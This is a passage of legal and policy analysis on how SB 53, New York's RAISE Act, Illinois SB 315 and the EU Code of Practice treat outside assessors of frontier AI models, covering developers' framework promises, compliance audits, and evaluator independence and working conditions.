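The earlier version of the RAISE Act required developers to write their safety protocol in enough detail for "the developer or a third party" to see readily whether the company had followed it, according to DLA Piper (2025). It also required them to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to replicate the tests, according to a summary on JD Supra. Both rules would have made an outsider's work easier, but neither required developers to use an outside assessor, and the final text contains neither rule. The findings at the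 start of the New York State Senate bill call for mandatory disclosures and state an intent "to create more transparency", but give no sign that legislators wanted to require outside assessment.

#### The published analyses

Lawyers and policy analysts have summarised the clause differently. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, lists "using third parties to assess potential for risk" among the things the framework would require. DLA Piper's summary of SB 53 (October 2025) lists the use of third parties among the things developers "must describe". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* keeps the statute's wording on how the developer "handles" each item.

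These differences are weak evidence. MultiState summarizes a long list in one sentence that omits the word "describe", and it gives no argument for a duty to use third parties. The two law firms follow the text more closely, but they don't address a company that uses no third parties.

On balance, both laws require a developer to say whether it uses third parties, but neither requires it to use them. A framework that states "we use none" probably complies, but one that never mentions outside assessors breaks the law. Reading the laws to require outside assessment would add less than it seems to, because neither sets a minimum number, frequency or depth of assessments, and a company could argue that a single external test of one model for one risk was enough.

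### How a description becomes binding

At a hearing in July 2025, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, described SB 53's basic method: developers would define their own safety protocols, and "they will be making those public, and then they will have to follow them" (Bloomberg Law, *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025).

If a company's framework promises external biological testing before every release and the company releases a model without it, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty. Neither law requires the test, but the company must "implement" and "comply with" its framework. The size of the penalty depends on the violation's severity, and the attorney general does not have to show that the model harmed anyone.

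The transparency report makes such a breach harder to hide, because it must summarise the extent of evaluators' involvement and the other steps the developer took to fulfil its framework for that model. A developer that skipped a promised test can either leave it out of the report, and a careful reader may notice the gap, or falsely claim that the test took place.

The second choice would break a separate rule. Both laws bar a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it implements or complies with its framework. They also bar every frontier developer from making such statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A small developer has no duty to mention external testing, but if it advertises such testing, it must do so accurately.

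A statement can be misleading even if it isn't made up. If a report claims "extensive independent testing" and the evaluator had two days with an early version of the model, an attorney general would have a plausible case. The company escapes liability if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An honest but unreasonable belief that two days counts as extensive would not be enough.

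Enforcement depends on the attorney general finding out about violations. The RAISE Act expressly gives private parties no right to sue over them. In California, SB 53's whistleblower provision protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. The July version of the bill would also have barred contracts that stop outside organisations from reporting such violations if they supply services for assessing catastrophic risk, which would have covered many external evaluators. The September amendments removed contractors from the protections, so an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement cannot rely on SB 53 to report that a company never ran a promised test. New York's new article has no whistleblower provision.

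The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, and legislators cut it from $10 million in September. The business groups in the floor analysis still called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error. Neither law specifies whether breaking the same promise over four model releases counts as one violation or four.

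Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because companies would "be publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks", according to its letter in the same analysis. But this accountability also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that promises in writing to have every model tested externally risks a penalty under the compliance rule if it skips a test, but it could avoid that risk by doing the same testing and writing only that it "may" do so.

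### Changing or redacting the framework

A developer can withdraw a promise by changing its framework. If the change is material, both laws require the developer to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval, and neither law sets a standard for the justification. A statement such as "External testing delayed our releases without finding new risks" would apparently be enough, if it were true.

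The 30-day period also leaves it unclear which version of the framework applies before a company publishes a change. Suppose a company decides on 1 March to drop its promise of external testing, releases a model without it on 5 March, and publishes the revised framework on 31 March. The company would argue that the revised framework applied from 1 March and that it published on time. The attorney general would reply that the company must comply with its published framework, which on 5 March still promised a test. The texts don't resolve this, although the second view fits their purpose better, since the public could otherwise never rely on the published version. The company would also have knowingly left an outdated statement on its website, which might count as misleading, so a cautious company would publish the change before releasing the model.

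Redactions limit what readers learn but do not change the developer's obligations. Under AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York text, a developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns permit, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years.

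When describing an outside assessment, a developer might redact the method of a biological test or the details of a safeguard that an evaluator defeated. It would be harder to justify redacting the evaluator's involvement. The business groups wanted an outright exemption for confidential information, arguing that a requirement to justify redactions gave it less protection. Under the law as passed, readers can at least see that something was redacted and roughly why.

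### Three invented framework sentences

The effect of these rules depends heavily on how a developer phrases its framework.

A company that writes "We will have every new model tested externally" would break that promise by releasing a single new model without an external test, and it could not defend itself by arguing that the test was unnecessary. But the promise has gaps. It sets no deadline, so the company might claim that a test a month after release was soon enough. It names no risks, so one cyber test might satisfy it, whereas the EU Code requires external evaluation for each systemic risk. It does not say whether a substantially modified version of an old model counts as "new". It covers only testing, so it does not commit the company to having anyone review its risk estimate. In New York, the attorney general could use these gaps to argue that the framework lacks detail.

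A company that writes "We may engage evaluators where appropriate" commits itself to almost nothing, because it can decide both whether to engage evaluators and when doing so is appropriate. The EU Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for its purpose, but neither state law defines the term. A company that never engaged an evaluator would still comply with the sentence, though the sentence could be misleading if the company had already decided never to engage one.

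The weaker point of this sentence is its adequacy as a description. It is probably adequate in California, but New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles the use of third parties, and six words with no criteria do not seem to do that. The company could fix this by explaining who decides whether to engage evaluators and on what grounds, such as a model crossing a capability threshold, but it would then have to follow those criteria. Changing "may" to "will" would similarly commit the company to engaging an evaluator whenever the conditions were met.

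On the better reading of California's clause, a developer can comply by stating that it uses no third parties. For New York, it should probably also give its reasons and explain who inside the company checks the assessments instead. Each transparency report would then state that no outside evaluators were involved.

This sentence can also become false if the company later hires a laboratory to test a model. If that change is material, the company would have to publish a revised framework with a justification. An attorney general is unlikely to pursue a company for using more outside assessment than it described, but the mismatch would still be awkward. A company that has signed the EU Code could seldom write this sentence truthfully, because the Code requires external evaluation of most new flagship models. The sentence suits a company that has not signed, or one whose models all fall under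 the Code's exceptions.

### Internal use and access before release

Neither law requires a developer to publish anything specific about whether outsiders have assessed a model that it uses only internally. The transparency report is due when the developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party.

During that year the state would receive the company's regular summaries of internal-use risk, which don't have to describe third-party involvement. The duty to summarise "any assessment" probably covers one carried out by an outside body, but the summary need not identify that body. The summaries are confidential, and both states exempt them from public records laws. California's July text would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments.

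The framework can partly fill this gap. Its clause on third parties also applies to models that have not been deployed, and another item covers how the developer manages risks from internal use. A company that promised external testing "before extensive internal use" would have to keep that promise, although outsiders would have little means of checking.

Both laws' definitions of deployment exclude making a model available to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. Without this exclusion, giving an unreleased model to an evaluator would count as deployment, and the developer would have to publish its transparency report before the evaluator had started, even though the report is supposed to summarise the results of the assessments.

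"Primary purpose" leaves some room for dispute. A security firm that receives a model for a month of testing is clearly evaluating it. A business customer that gets early access, uses the model in its daily work and sends feedback is harder to classify. If the customer is mainly using the model for its own work, the developer has deployed it and must publish a transparency report.

### What New York could add by rule

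In New York, section 1429 lets the office that receives developers' reports make rules to implement the article and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The section gives a non-exhaustive list of examples, including sending frameworks to the office and sharing plans and protocols.

The office could probably require developers to report who assessed a model, how long the assessment took, what access the assessor had, and what the contract stopped the assessor from disclosing. These are close to the items California dropped in 2025, and all are plainly reporting requirements. The office might also specify how much detail a framework needs on third parties, to implement the words "in detail".

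A rule requiring developers to hire an outside assessor would be much harder to defend, and a developer that challenged it would have a good chance of success. The office's power to add requirements covers "reporting or publication", and commissioning an assessment is neither. The office could rely on its general power to implement the article only if the article already contained such a duty, which it probably does not. Its annual reports, due from January 2028, may propose changes to the law, so the office could still recommend that the legislature create the duty.

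Section 1428 requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the office, renew it at least every two years, and include "all the information required by the office". It then lists basic facts such as the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts. The office could also try to add questions about outside assessors to the form, but developers could object that the list shows what kind of information the legislature had in mind. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

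California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. SB 53 lets it make rules that recognise federal incident-reporting standards as a substitute for the state's own. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but that review does not cover the third-party clauses. California would need a new statute to require more information from developers about their outside assessors.

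## Independent audits of whether a developer follows its own framework

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks, but neither requires anyone outside the company to check that they do. Under the EU Code, signatories mostly do the yearly check themselves. An Illinois law requires an independent compliance audit every year from 2028. Lawmakers in California and New York proposed similar audits, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law without them.

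### What a compliance auditor checks

A compliance auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework. For each commitment, the auditor looks for evidence such as test logs, dated approvals and interviews with staff. If the company committed to running a test before release, the auditor has to establish that it ran the test on the right model and before the release date, but does not have to assess whether the test was a good one.

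Suppose a company promises in its framework that five employees will spend a day before each release trying to get the model to break into a practice network. It also promises that the head of safety will read the results, and that it will delay the release if the model gains full control of the network. The company then tests a new model, which gets about halfway into the network, and the head of safety reads the results and approves the release. An auditor finds the logs and the signed approval, both dated before the release, and reports full compliance.

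The model could still be dangerous. A criminal group would spend weeks on the attempt, not a day, and would give the model better tools. A model that gets halfway through in a day might well finish in a month. A risk reviewer would probably object to the release, but the compliance auditor has no grounds to, because the company kept all three promises.

A company can also fail an audit although its model is harmless, for instance by publishing a required document late.

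How much an audit reveals about risk depends largely on the standard the auditor applies, and American lawmakers have tried two kinds. An audit against the company's own framework can be no more demanding than that framework, whereas an auditor applying a statute that forbids unreasonably dangerous releases has to form some view of the danger.

| Audit clause | Annual audits begin | Auditor measures compliance with | What becomes public |
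|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 1 January 2026 | The bill's safety duties | Redacted report |
| RAISE Act, early prints (2025) | When the law takes effect, or 90 days after a developer becomes "large" | The bill's safety duties | Redacted report |
| SB 53, July 2025 amendment | 1 January 2030 | The developer's own protocol | Anonymised state summary |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed 2026) | 1 January 2028 | The act's section on frameworks | Redacted summary |
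| New York S. 10373 (introduced 2026) | When the law takes effect | The developer's own framework | Summary by the auditor |

### The audits that California and New York dropped

#### SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an auditor every year from 2026 and give the auditor access to unredacted materials. The audit report would have had to assess the steps the developer took to comply, list any breaches and examine internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had the power to ensure it. The developer would have had to publish the report, redacting it only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information.

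The audit would have covered all the safety duties in SB 1047's central section, including the duty to withhold a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or similar harm. An auditor could hardly have confirmed compliance with that duty without judging the risk, so auditors would have done part of a risk reviewer's job. In the cyberattack example, the auditor could have asked whether a one-day test by five employees amounted to reasonable care.

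The bill also required auditors to follow best practice and, eventually, regulations from a state agency. An auditor who intentionally or recklessly broke the audit rules could face civil penalties.

Governor Newsom's veto ended the audit along with the rest of the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes long passages of his veto message. In them, he objects that the bill selected models by size and cost, ignored whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, and was not based on evidence, but he does not object to audits. The expert working group he then convened called third-party risk assessment "essential" in its June 2025 report.

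#### The 2030 audit in SB 53

The committee relied on that report when it added an audit to SB 53 in July 2025. It compared a developer that assesses itself without independent oversight to a student grading their own exam. From 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to answer two questions:

- Had the developer "substantially complied" with its safety and security protocol, as the bill then called the framework?
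- Was any part of the protocol too unclear for the auditor to tell?

The auditor needed at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and one with technical expertise in model safety. The developer had to hand over everything it had produced to comply with the law, plus anything else the auditor reasonably needed.

Outsiders would have learned much less from this audit than from SB 1047's. The developer would have kept the full report, and the attorney general would have received only a "high-level summary", which the public could not have obtained through a records request. The state's annual report would have merged the summaries into anonymous totals, so Californians might have learned that some developers had broken their protocols, but not which ones.

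The September amendments removed the audit requirement, among other changes meant to address the opposition's concerns. The opposition letters in the July analysis do not show what those concerns were, because they are about the text of 8 July, before the committee added the requirement.

A shortage of qualified auditors is a plausible reason for the audit clause's removal. People who commented on the working group's draft report in March 2025 had described the field as immature, and the same worry had come up over other Californian audit bills. The committee had delayed the audit until 2030 to give the field time to grow, but the clause was still removed.

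#### The early RAISE Act

New York's bill began with an audit clause that closely followed SB 1047's. Assembly bill *A. 6453* and print A of its Senate companion both required an annual audit of compliance with the bill's safety duties, which, as in SB 1047, included a ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither version gave auditors years to prepare. Under the Senate print, a developer that broke the audit requirement could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

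The bill probably no longer contained the audit clause when the legislature passed it in June 2025, but the evidence is indirect. In July 2025 the Californian committee still described the passed bill as requiring audits, and called this arguably its most significant difference from SB 53. However, the committee's footnote links to print A, not to the later print B. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, links to print B when it describes the passed bill. It praises the bill's safety standards, but cites Illinois and Michigan, not New York, as examples of states with audit bills.

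MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms that the final law omits the audit requirement in earlier drafts, but does not explain why. If the requirement was removed before June 2025, Governor Hochul's later deal to align the law with California's cannot have been the cause.

Early versions of New York's RAISE Act required an audit every year, but the final law requires none. Some reporting has confused the versions. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) states that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify.

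### Illinois SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. He did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, and its supporters included OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*).

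The act applies to the same large frontier developers as the laws in California and New York. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The first audit reports may therefore not appear until well into 2028.

#### What the auditor examines

Each year, a large developer must retain "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the act's section on frontier AI frameworks (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor's report must state whether the developer complied and include recommendations.

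This audit is wider than SB 53's would have been, because the auditor checks the company against a section of the law as well as its own framework. The auditor can probably check whether the framework covers every topic the act requires, and a framework that omitted one would fail. The required topics include risk thresholds, mitigations, security and third-party evaluations, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

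The Illinois audit is narrower than SB 1047's. The obligations that the National Law Review lists don't include a ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, so the company in the cyberattack example would probably pass in Illinois too, if its framework covered the other topics.

The audit could still make promises of external testing more reliable. If a developer promises in its framework that outsiders will test every model for biological risks, the auditor should check whether that testing took place. Under SB 53 alone, California's attorney general might never learn of a skipped test. If a company publishes one framework for all three states, Illinois auditors would also be checking the document that binds it in California and New York.

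#### Who sees the results

The public gets a redacted summary of each audit. The full report goes to Illinois's emergency management agency and to its attorney general, who alone can enforce the act. The attorney general can therefore consult the complete findings when deciding whether to sue, whereas the SB 53 clause would have supplied only a high-level summary. Penalties under the Illinois act can reach $3 million per violation, according to CBS News.

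According to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), the act also sets rules on auditors' access and on how long developers must keep the results. CBS News reports that later amendments clarified who qualifies as an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. The amendments responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, the state emergency agency, Anthropic and Secure AI, a non-profit that supported the audit requirement.

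Congress could override the requirement before the first audit if it passes the FRONTIER Act with the bar on state auditing rules intact.

### New York's S. 10373 and two Californian laws

On 15 May 2026, less than two months after Hochul signed the final RAISE Act, Senator Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which would add an annual audit to the Act. The bill went to the Committee on Internet and Technology. If it does not pass by the end of 2026, when New York's two-year legislative session ends, it will have to be reintroduced.

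The bill calls the auditor a "third party verifier". The verifier's report must answer four questions:

1. Has the developer complied with its framework, and where has it not?
2. Where does the framework need more clarity or detail so that someone can assess compliance?
3. Are the developer's redactions in its published documents lawful?
4. Do the developer's statements about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance conflict with the verifier's findings?

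The second question resembles one in the SB 53 amendment. The third would fill a gap in current law, because readers of a redacted framework can see the company's justification for a redaction but cannot check it. The verifier could check it because the bill gives the verifier access to the unredacted versions.

The fourth question comes closest to a review of risk, but the verifier only has to compare the company's statements with the results of a compliance audit and does not have to estimate the risk separately. Suppose a company announces that its new model poses "minimal" cyber risk. If the verifier found that the company had skipped the cyber tests its framework required, the announcement would arguably conflict with that finding. But if the company had run weak tests exactly as promised, the verifier might have no finding that contradicts the announcement.

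The verifier would publish a summary of the report within 60 days of completing it. The developer would then have 15 days to link to the summary from its website. The summary would have to leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The public could not request the full report, but the attorney general and the state office that oversees the RAISE Act could inspect an unredacted copy.

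This would give the public more information than the SB 53 amendment would have, because the summary is about a named company. How much more would depend on regulations the office must adopt by July 2028, which would set the minimum contents of the report, the contents of the summary and the access developers must provide. From 2029, developers could use only verifiers accredited by the office.

The bill would extend the RAISE Act's existing penalties only to developers that broke the audit rules. A verifier who wrote a careless report could lose accreditation but would face no fine under the bill, whereas SB 1047 and the SB 53 amendment included civil penalties for auditors.

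California also returned to auditing in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced AB 1405, chaired the committee that added the audit to SB 53. In July 2025, that committee listed AB 1405 among measures that would require AI audits or set up frameworks for third-party auditing. The difference matters to developers because a framework can set rules for auditors without requiring companies to hire one.

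### The arguments over mandatory audits

The main argument for mandatory audits is that a developer's promises are hard to enforce if nobody checks them. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so the state may act only in fairly egregious cases. If a company quietly shortens a promised two-week test to two days, perhaps a dozen employees would know, and they might all be unwilling to report it. An annual auditor would routinely ask for the test logs, and employees who expect this are more likely to run the full test.

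The working group also argues that competition can reward safety if companies disclose their safety measures and outsiders verify them, because careful companies then get credit for their work and careless ones are easier to identify. The group suggests that verified compliance might also reduce a developer's exposure to lawsuits.

The committee also used some of the working group's other arguments to justify a compliance audit, but they fit such an audit poorly. The group praises third-party evaluation for its scale and diversity, since thousands of people with varied backgrounds are willing to examine models. A single firm hired to read a company's records offers neither. The group also values assessors who have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer, as distinct from "second-party contractors". An auditor whom the developer hires and pays looks more like a contractor in that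 sense. The argument about enforcing promises does not depend on these other arguments.

#### Too few auditors

Critics doubt that enough qualified auditors exist. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, replied that lawmakers had looked into this and found both small specialist firms and large international accounting firms that could do the work. The Californian committee accepted that the field was young, but argued that government should help create markets that serve the public when economic forces alone do not, and that a legal requirement with a long lead time would help create one for audits.

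The objection is weaker for compliance audits than for risk reviews. Accounting firms already check whether companies follow their own procedures, and much of the evidence in a compliance audit is ordinary records. Technical knowledge matters more when the auditor has to decide whether a test the company ran was the one it had promised. Demand for audits would also be small at first, since the laws cover only a handful of developers. Didech's confidence will not be tested until the first Illinois audits in 2028.

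#### No agreed standards

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told Illinois lawmakers that the audit would force private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Under these laws, however, auditors usually check a developer against a document it wrote itself, so they don't need a national standard to establish whether it ran a test it had promised to run.

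That reply works only when the developer's promise is precise. If a developer promises "appropriate" testing in its framework, the auditor has to decide what was appropriate, and two auditors could reasonably disagree. The SB 53 amendment and S. 10373 partly solve this by having the auditor report unclear passages. TechNet's objection would have been stronger against SB 1047 and the early RAISE Act, which would have required auditors to apply the phrase "unreasonable risk" with no agreed way to measure it.

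Lawmakers therefore face a trade-off in deciding what auditors should assess. Auditors can reach fairly objective findings if they only check whether a developer followed its framework, but those findings reveal little about whether a model is safe. Whether the risk is reasonable matters most, but there is much less agreement on how to judge it.

#### Cost and confidentiality

Audit fees are unlikely to be a serious burden for companies this large. A hypothetical $2 million fee would be 0.4% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Staff time would add to the cost, especially if several states required separate audits.

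Confidentiality is a more serious concern. Auditors need unredacted documents, which may describe how a company protects its models from theft or which safeguards testers defeated. A leak from an auditor could help an attacker. The laws limit what auditors and developers publish, but those limits do not stop someone from breaking into the auditor's systems. S. 10373 addresses this by requiring the state office to make rules that protect developers' trade secrets and cybersecurity.

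#### False assurance

A clean audit may persuade people that a model is safe, even though the audit shows only that the company followed its own framework. Newsom warned in his veto message that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security", although he meant its focus on the largest models. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 would allow a framework that amounts to "we do essentially nothing". A company with that framework could pass a strict compliance audit every year.

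A developer that advertised a clean compliance audit as proof that its model could not cause a catastrophe would risk breaking the existing ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A published summary of the audit could also help prevent this misuse by stating that the auditor did not assess the model's safety.

Neither measure strengthens a weak framework. To address this, Americans for Responsible Innovation wants minimum standards for what developers promise, as well as outside verification that they keep those promises. It cites the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, which required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable risks. The final act contains neither standard, so its duty to follow the framework holds a company only to what the company promised in it.

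Audits could weaken frameworks, because developers already have a reason to promise less and a yearly check would give them another. Under S. 10373, the verifier could report that a commitment was too vague to assess but could not require the developer to write a stronger one.

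## Who chooses and pays the assessor, and what makes one independent

Under all three instruments, developers choose their own outside assessors and may pay them. Only the EU Code requires the assessor to be independent, and its definition leaves it unclear whether several common arrangements qualify. The European Commission can also appoint its own experts under the AI Act, but as of early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had.

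### Who selects and who pays

Appendix 3.5 of the Code lets the signatory choose its own external evaluator, and nothing in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the AI Office a say in advance. The signatory only has to explain its choice in the Model Report, under Measure 7.4(3), "based on the qualification criteria". Those criteria cover expertise, information security and confidentiality. Independence is a separate requirement, so on a literal reading the signatory does not have to explain why it considers its evaluator independent, though the AI Office can still ask.

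The Code has no rule on who pays an evaluator's fee, but signatories must give external evaluators adequate resources, which Appendix 3.4 describes as computing budgets, staffing and engineering support. Signatories therefore bear part of the cost, in money or in kind.

Neither SB 53 nor the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* specifies who selects third parties or requires them to be independent, so the developer chooses them by default.

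Neither law defines "third party", so even a sister company might count as one. New York's law defines an "affiliate" as a person under common control with another, but it doesn't exclude affiliates from being third parties. The definition of "deploy" uses the same phrase, so if a sister company is a third party, giving it a model for everyday use is a deployment and the developer must publish a transparency report. A developer could not easily treat its sister company as a third party for assessments but not for deployment. Calling a sister company "independent" would also risk breaking the ban on misleading statements.

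### The Code's definition of independence

Under the Code's glossary, an "independent external" evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its subsidiaries or associates. The evaluator must also be free from the signatory's control in reaching conclusions, "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies".

The glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum required, so an evaluator needs both a contract that protects its conclusions and a policy on conflicts of interest. A respected professor who tests a model with only a few emails in place of such a contract would fail the control test, even if her findings were honest.

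The dependence test is vaguer, because the Code doesn't define dependence or limit how much of an evaluator's income may come from one developer. An evaluator would presumably fail if the signatory appoints its directors or if its work stops without the signatory's staff. The natural way to judge financial dependence is to ask whether the evaluator could afford to lose the signatory's money.

Both tests concern only the evaluator's ties to the signatory, so an evaluator funded entirely by a rival developer would pass, even though the rival might gain from a damaging result.

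#### The three qualifications

Appendix 3.5 requires an evaluator to:

- have significant expertise in the risk concerned, and skill and experience in evaluating models
- have appropriate information security
- agree to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any

Appendix 3.4 gives examples of suitable expertise for evaluation teams: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method that others have reviewed or widely used, or three years' work in the field. If the field is new, experience in a neighbouring one also counts. A two-year-old company could therefore qualify if its staff had done similar work elsewhere.

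Evaluators may have trouble proving their experience when their best work is covered by confidentiality agreements. In November 2026, the European Commission asked experts how to take such work into account. Until there is an answer, the criteria favour evaluators that publish, such as university groups, over firms that work mainly under contract.

### Five hard cases

A fee does not by itself make an evaluator dependent. If it did, hardly any commercial firm could do the work, and the resources signatories are to provide under the Code could disqualify the evaluators who received them. A security firm with 200 clients that charges one developer €300,000 for a test can afford to lose that client. The terms of payment matter as well as the amount. A developer that may withhold the fee until it approves the report has some control over the conclusions, and the evaluator would probably fail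 the control test even if the fee were small.

Free access to the model is less of a problem. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give it to independent evaluators after release, so accepting it could hardly stop them from counting as independent. But a research group that receives €500,000 a year of free model use for projects unrelated to the evaluation is in effect receiving a grant. If the group could not continue those projects without it, the developer has as much influence over the group as any other large funder would.

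An evaluator that earns 40% of its income from one developer probably fails the dependence test. If its annual income is €5 million, losing that client would cost it €2 million, and its managers would know this while writing the report. Large reserves or a long contract that guarantees payment whatever the findings would help its case, but the developer could still decline to renew the contract.

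For comparison, under the EU's 2014 Audit Regulation, a financial auditor that earns more than 15% of its fees from one listed company for three years in a row must inform the company's audit committee and discuss safeguards with it. The rule does not cover AI evaluators, and exceeding the threshold does not automatically end the audit. Still, 40% is well above that threshold.

The definition does not address an investor with stakes in both the developer and the evaluator. Suppose a fund owns a tenth of a signatory developer and most of its evaluator. A bad test result could cost the fund far more on its stake in the developer than the evaluator is worth. But the definition covers only dependence on the signatory and its "subsidiaries or associates", so an evaluator that depends on the fund still passes the dependence test as worded. The evaluator's conflict-of-interest policy would have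 to deal with the problem, for example by keeping the fund's representatives away from the work. The AI Office might want more than that if it read the definition in light of its purpose.

A government institute that tests models is the easiest of the five to accept as independent. Taxpayers fund it, and no developer appoints its managers. It may have other reasons to be lenient, since governments buy AI services and want domestic companies to succeed, but the Code's definition does not cover those. However, a signatory cannot count on an institute to accept an invitation to test a model or to publish the results, because the institute chooses its own work.

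### A small market and a scoring system

The market is so small that financial dependence is hard to avoid. An evaluator whose clients all pay the same amount needs at least seven of them to keep each below 15% of its income. The Code's drafters expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties, so an evaluator that only tests frontier models would have to work for a large share of the industry. Most evaluators will need grants, government work or customers in other fields to avoid depending on a few providers.

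Estimates of the supply of assessors are rough. The European Commission says over 70 organisations attended an AI Office workshop on model evaluation in December 2024, but they included research institutes, companies and government bodies, and not all of them sell or perform evaluations. For a narrower workshop in July 2026, the Office selected 20 organisations, partly for their experience in evaluating general-purpose models, and 19 took part. Neither figure is a count of evaluators that meet the Code's requirements.

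If ten providers each released two flagship models a year, the four compulsory risks alone would require 80 external evaluations, although one evaluator could cover several risks under one contract. Twenty organisations could perhaps manage that many, but not if most of them specialised in the same risk.

At the July workshop, the AI Office presented a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, reports positive feedback as well as questions and concerns, some about how to score financial and management independence. The Office says the report reflects its current view, which may change.

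A score works better here than a pass or fail. The evaluator with 40% of its income from one developer could score low on financial independence and high on expertise, and the AI Office could give its results less weight without ignoring them. The Commission also writes that evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational "influence". This is broader than the Code's "dependence", since a client can influence an evaluator that does not need its money. If the Office scores influence, evaluators with ordinary paid contracts may score lower.

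The Office consulted people with an interest in the outcome. It chose participants for their record in evaluations, so some of the organisations that commented on the criteria will presumably be scored under them. The participants also know the work best, and the Office would have found it hard to design the system without them.

### Working conditions before and after release

An evaluator with no ties to the developer can still produce a weak report if it has only two days, a restricted model and no right to publish. The Code therefore regulates the conditions under which evaluators work, but it gives different protections to those who test a model before release and those who get access afterwards.

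| Condition | Testing for the full assessment (Appendix 3.5) | Access after release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Signatory appoints, and explains its choice to the AI Office | Evaluators apply; signatory publishes its criteria |
| Model access | Adequate for the test, including internal signals and the least safeguarded version as appropriate | Free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains-of-thought and the least safeguarded version |
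| Information | Model specifications, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate | No specific rule |
| Time and resources | Adequate time, computing power, staff and engineering support | No specific rule beyond "adequate" free access |
| Signatory's use of the tests | No storing or analysing inputs and outputs without permission | Only to assess and mitigate systemic risk; no training on them without permission |
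| Retaliation | No specific ban | No legal or technical retaliation, on five conditions |
| Delay of publication | No time limit | Normally no more than 30 business days |

Evaluators who work before release get better testing conditions. They may need to see activations and gradients, the internal numbers that show how a model processes an input, and earlier results that help them decide where to look. The Code's rules on insider threats may also require background checks for evaluators with access to unreleased model parameters. The signatory decides how much access is adequate, but its Model Report must describe the access and resources it gave. Alternatively, it can have the evaluators send that description directly to the AI Office, which would let them tell the Office whether they had enough time.

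#### Publication

Evaluators with post-release access have the clearer right to publish. The signatory must have a public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, under which it can delay or block publication for at most 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

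Before release, whether evaluators can publish their findings depends on the contract. Measure 7.4(1) requires signatories to include any available evaluators' reports in the Model Report while leaving evaluators in control of publishing their findings, but only so far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A contract could therefore forbid publication altogether. But an evaluator that accepted a contract letting the signatory rewrite its conclusions would fail the control test. In either case, the public might never learn of an unwelcome result, but the AI Office should, because the signatory must report "all results" of evaluations relevant to the risk.

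#### Retaliation

The retaliation ban in Measure 3.5 protects evaluators who act responsibly. They must not:

- intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission
- intentionally access or use sensitive user data unlawfully
- intentionally use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
- use their findings to threaten anyone
- ignore the signatory's disclosure procedure

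*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for a similar legal safe harbour as part of wider programmes for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI.

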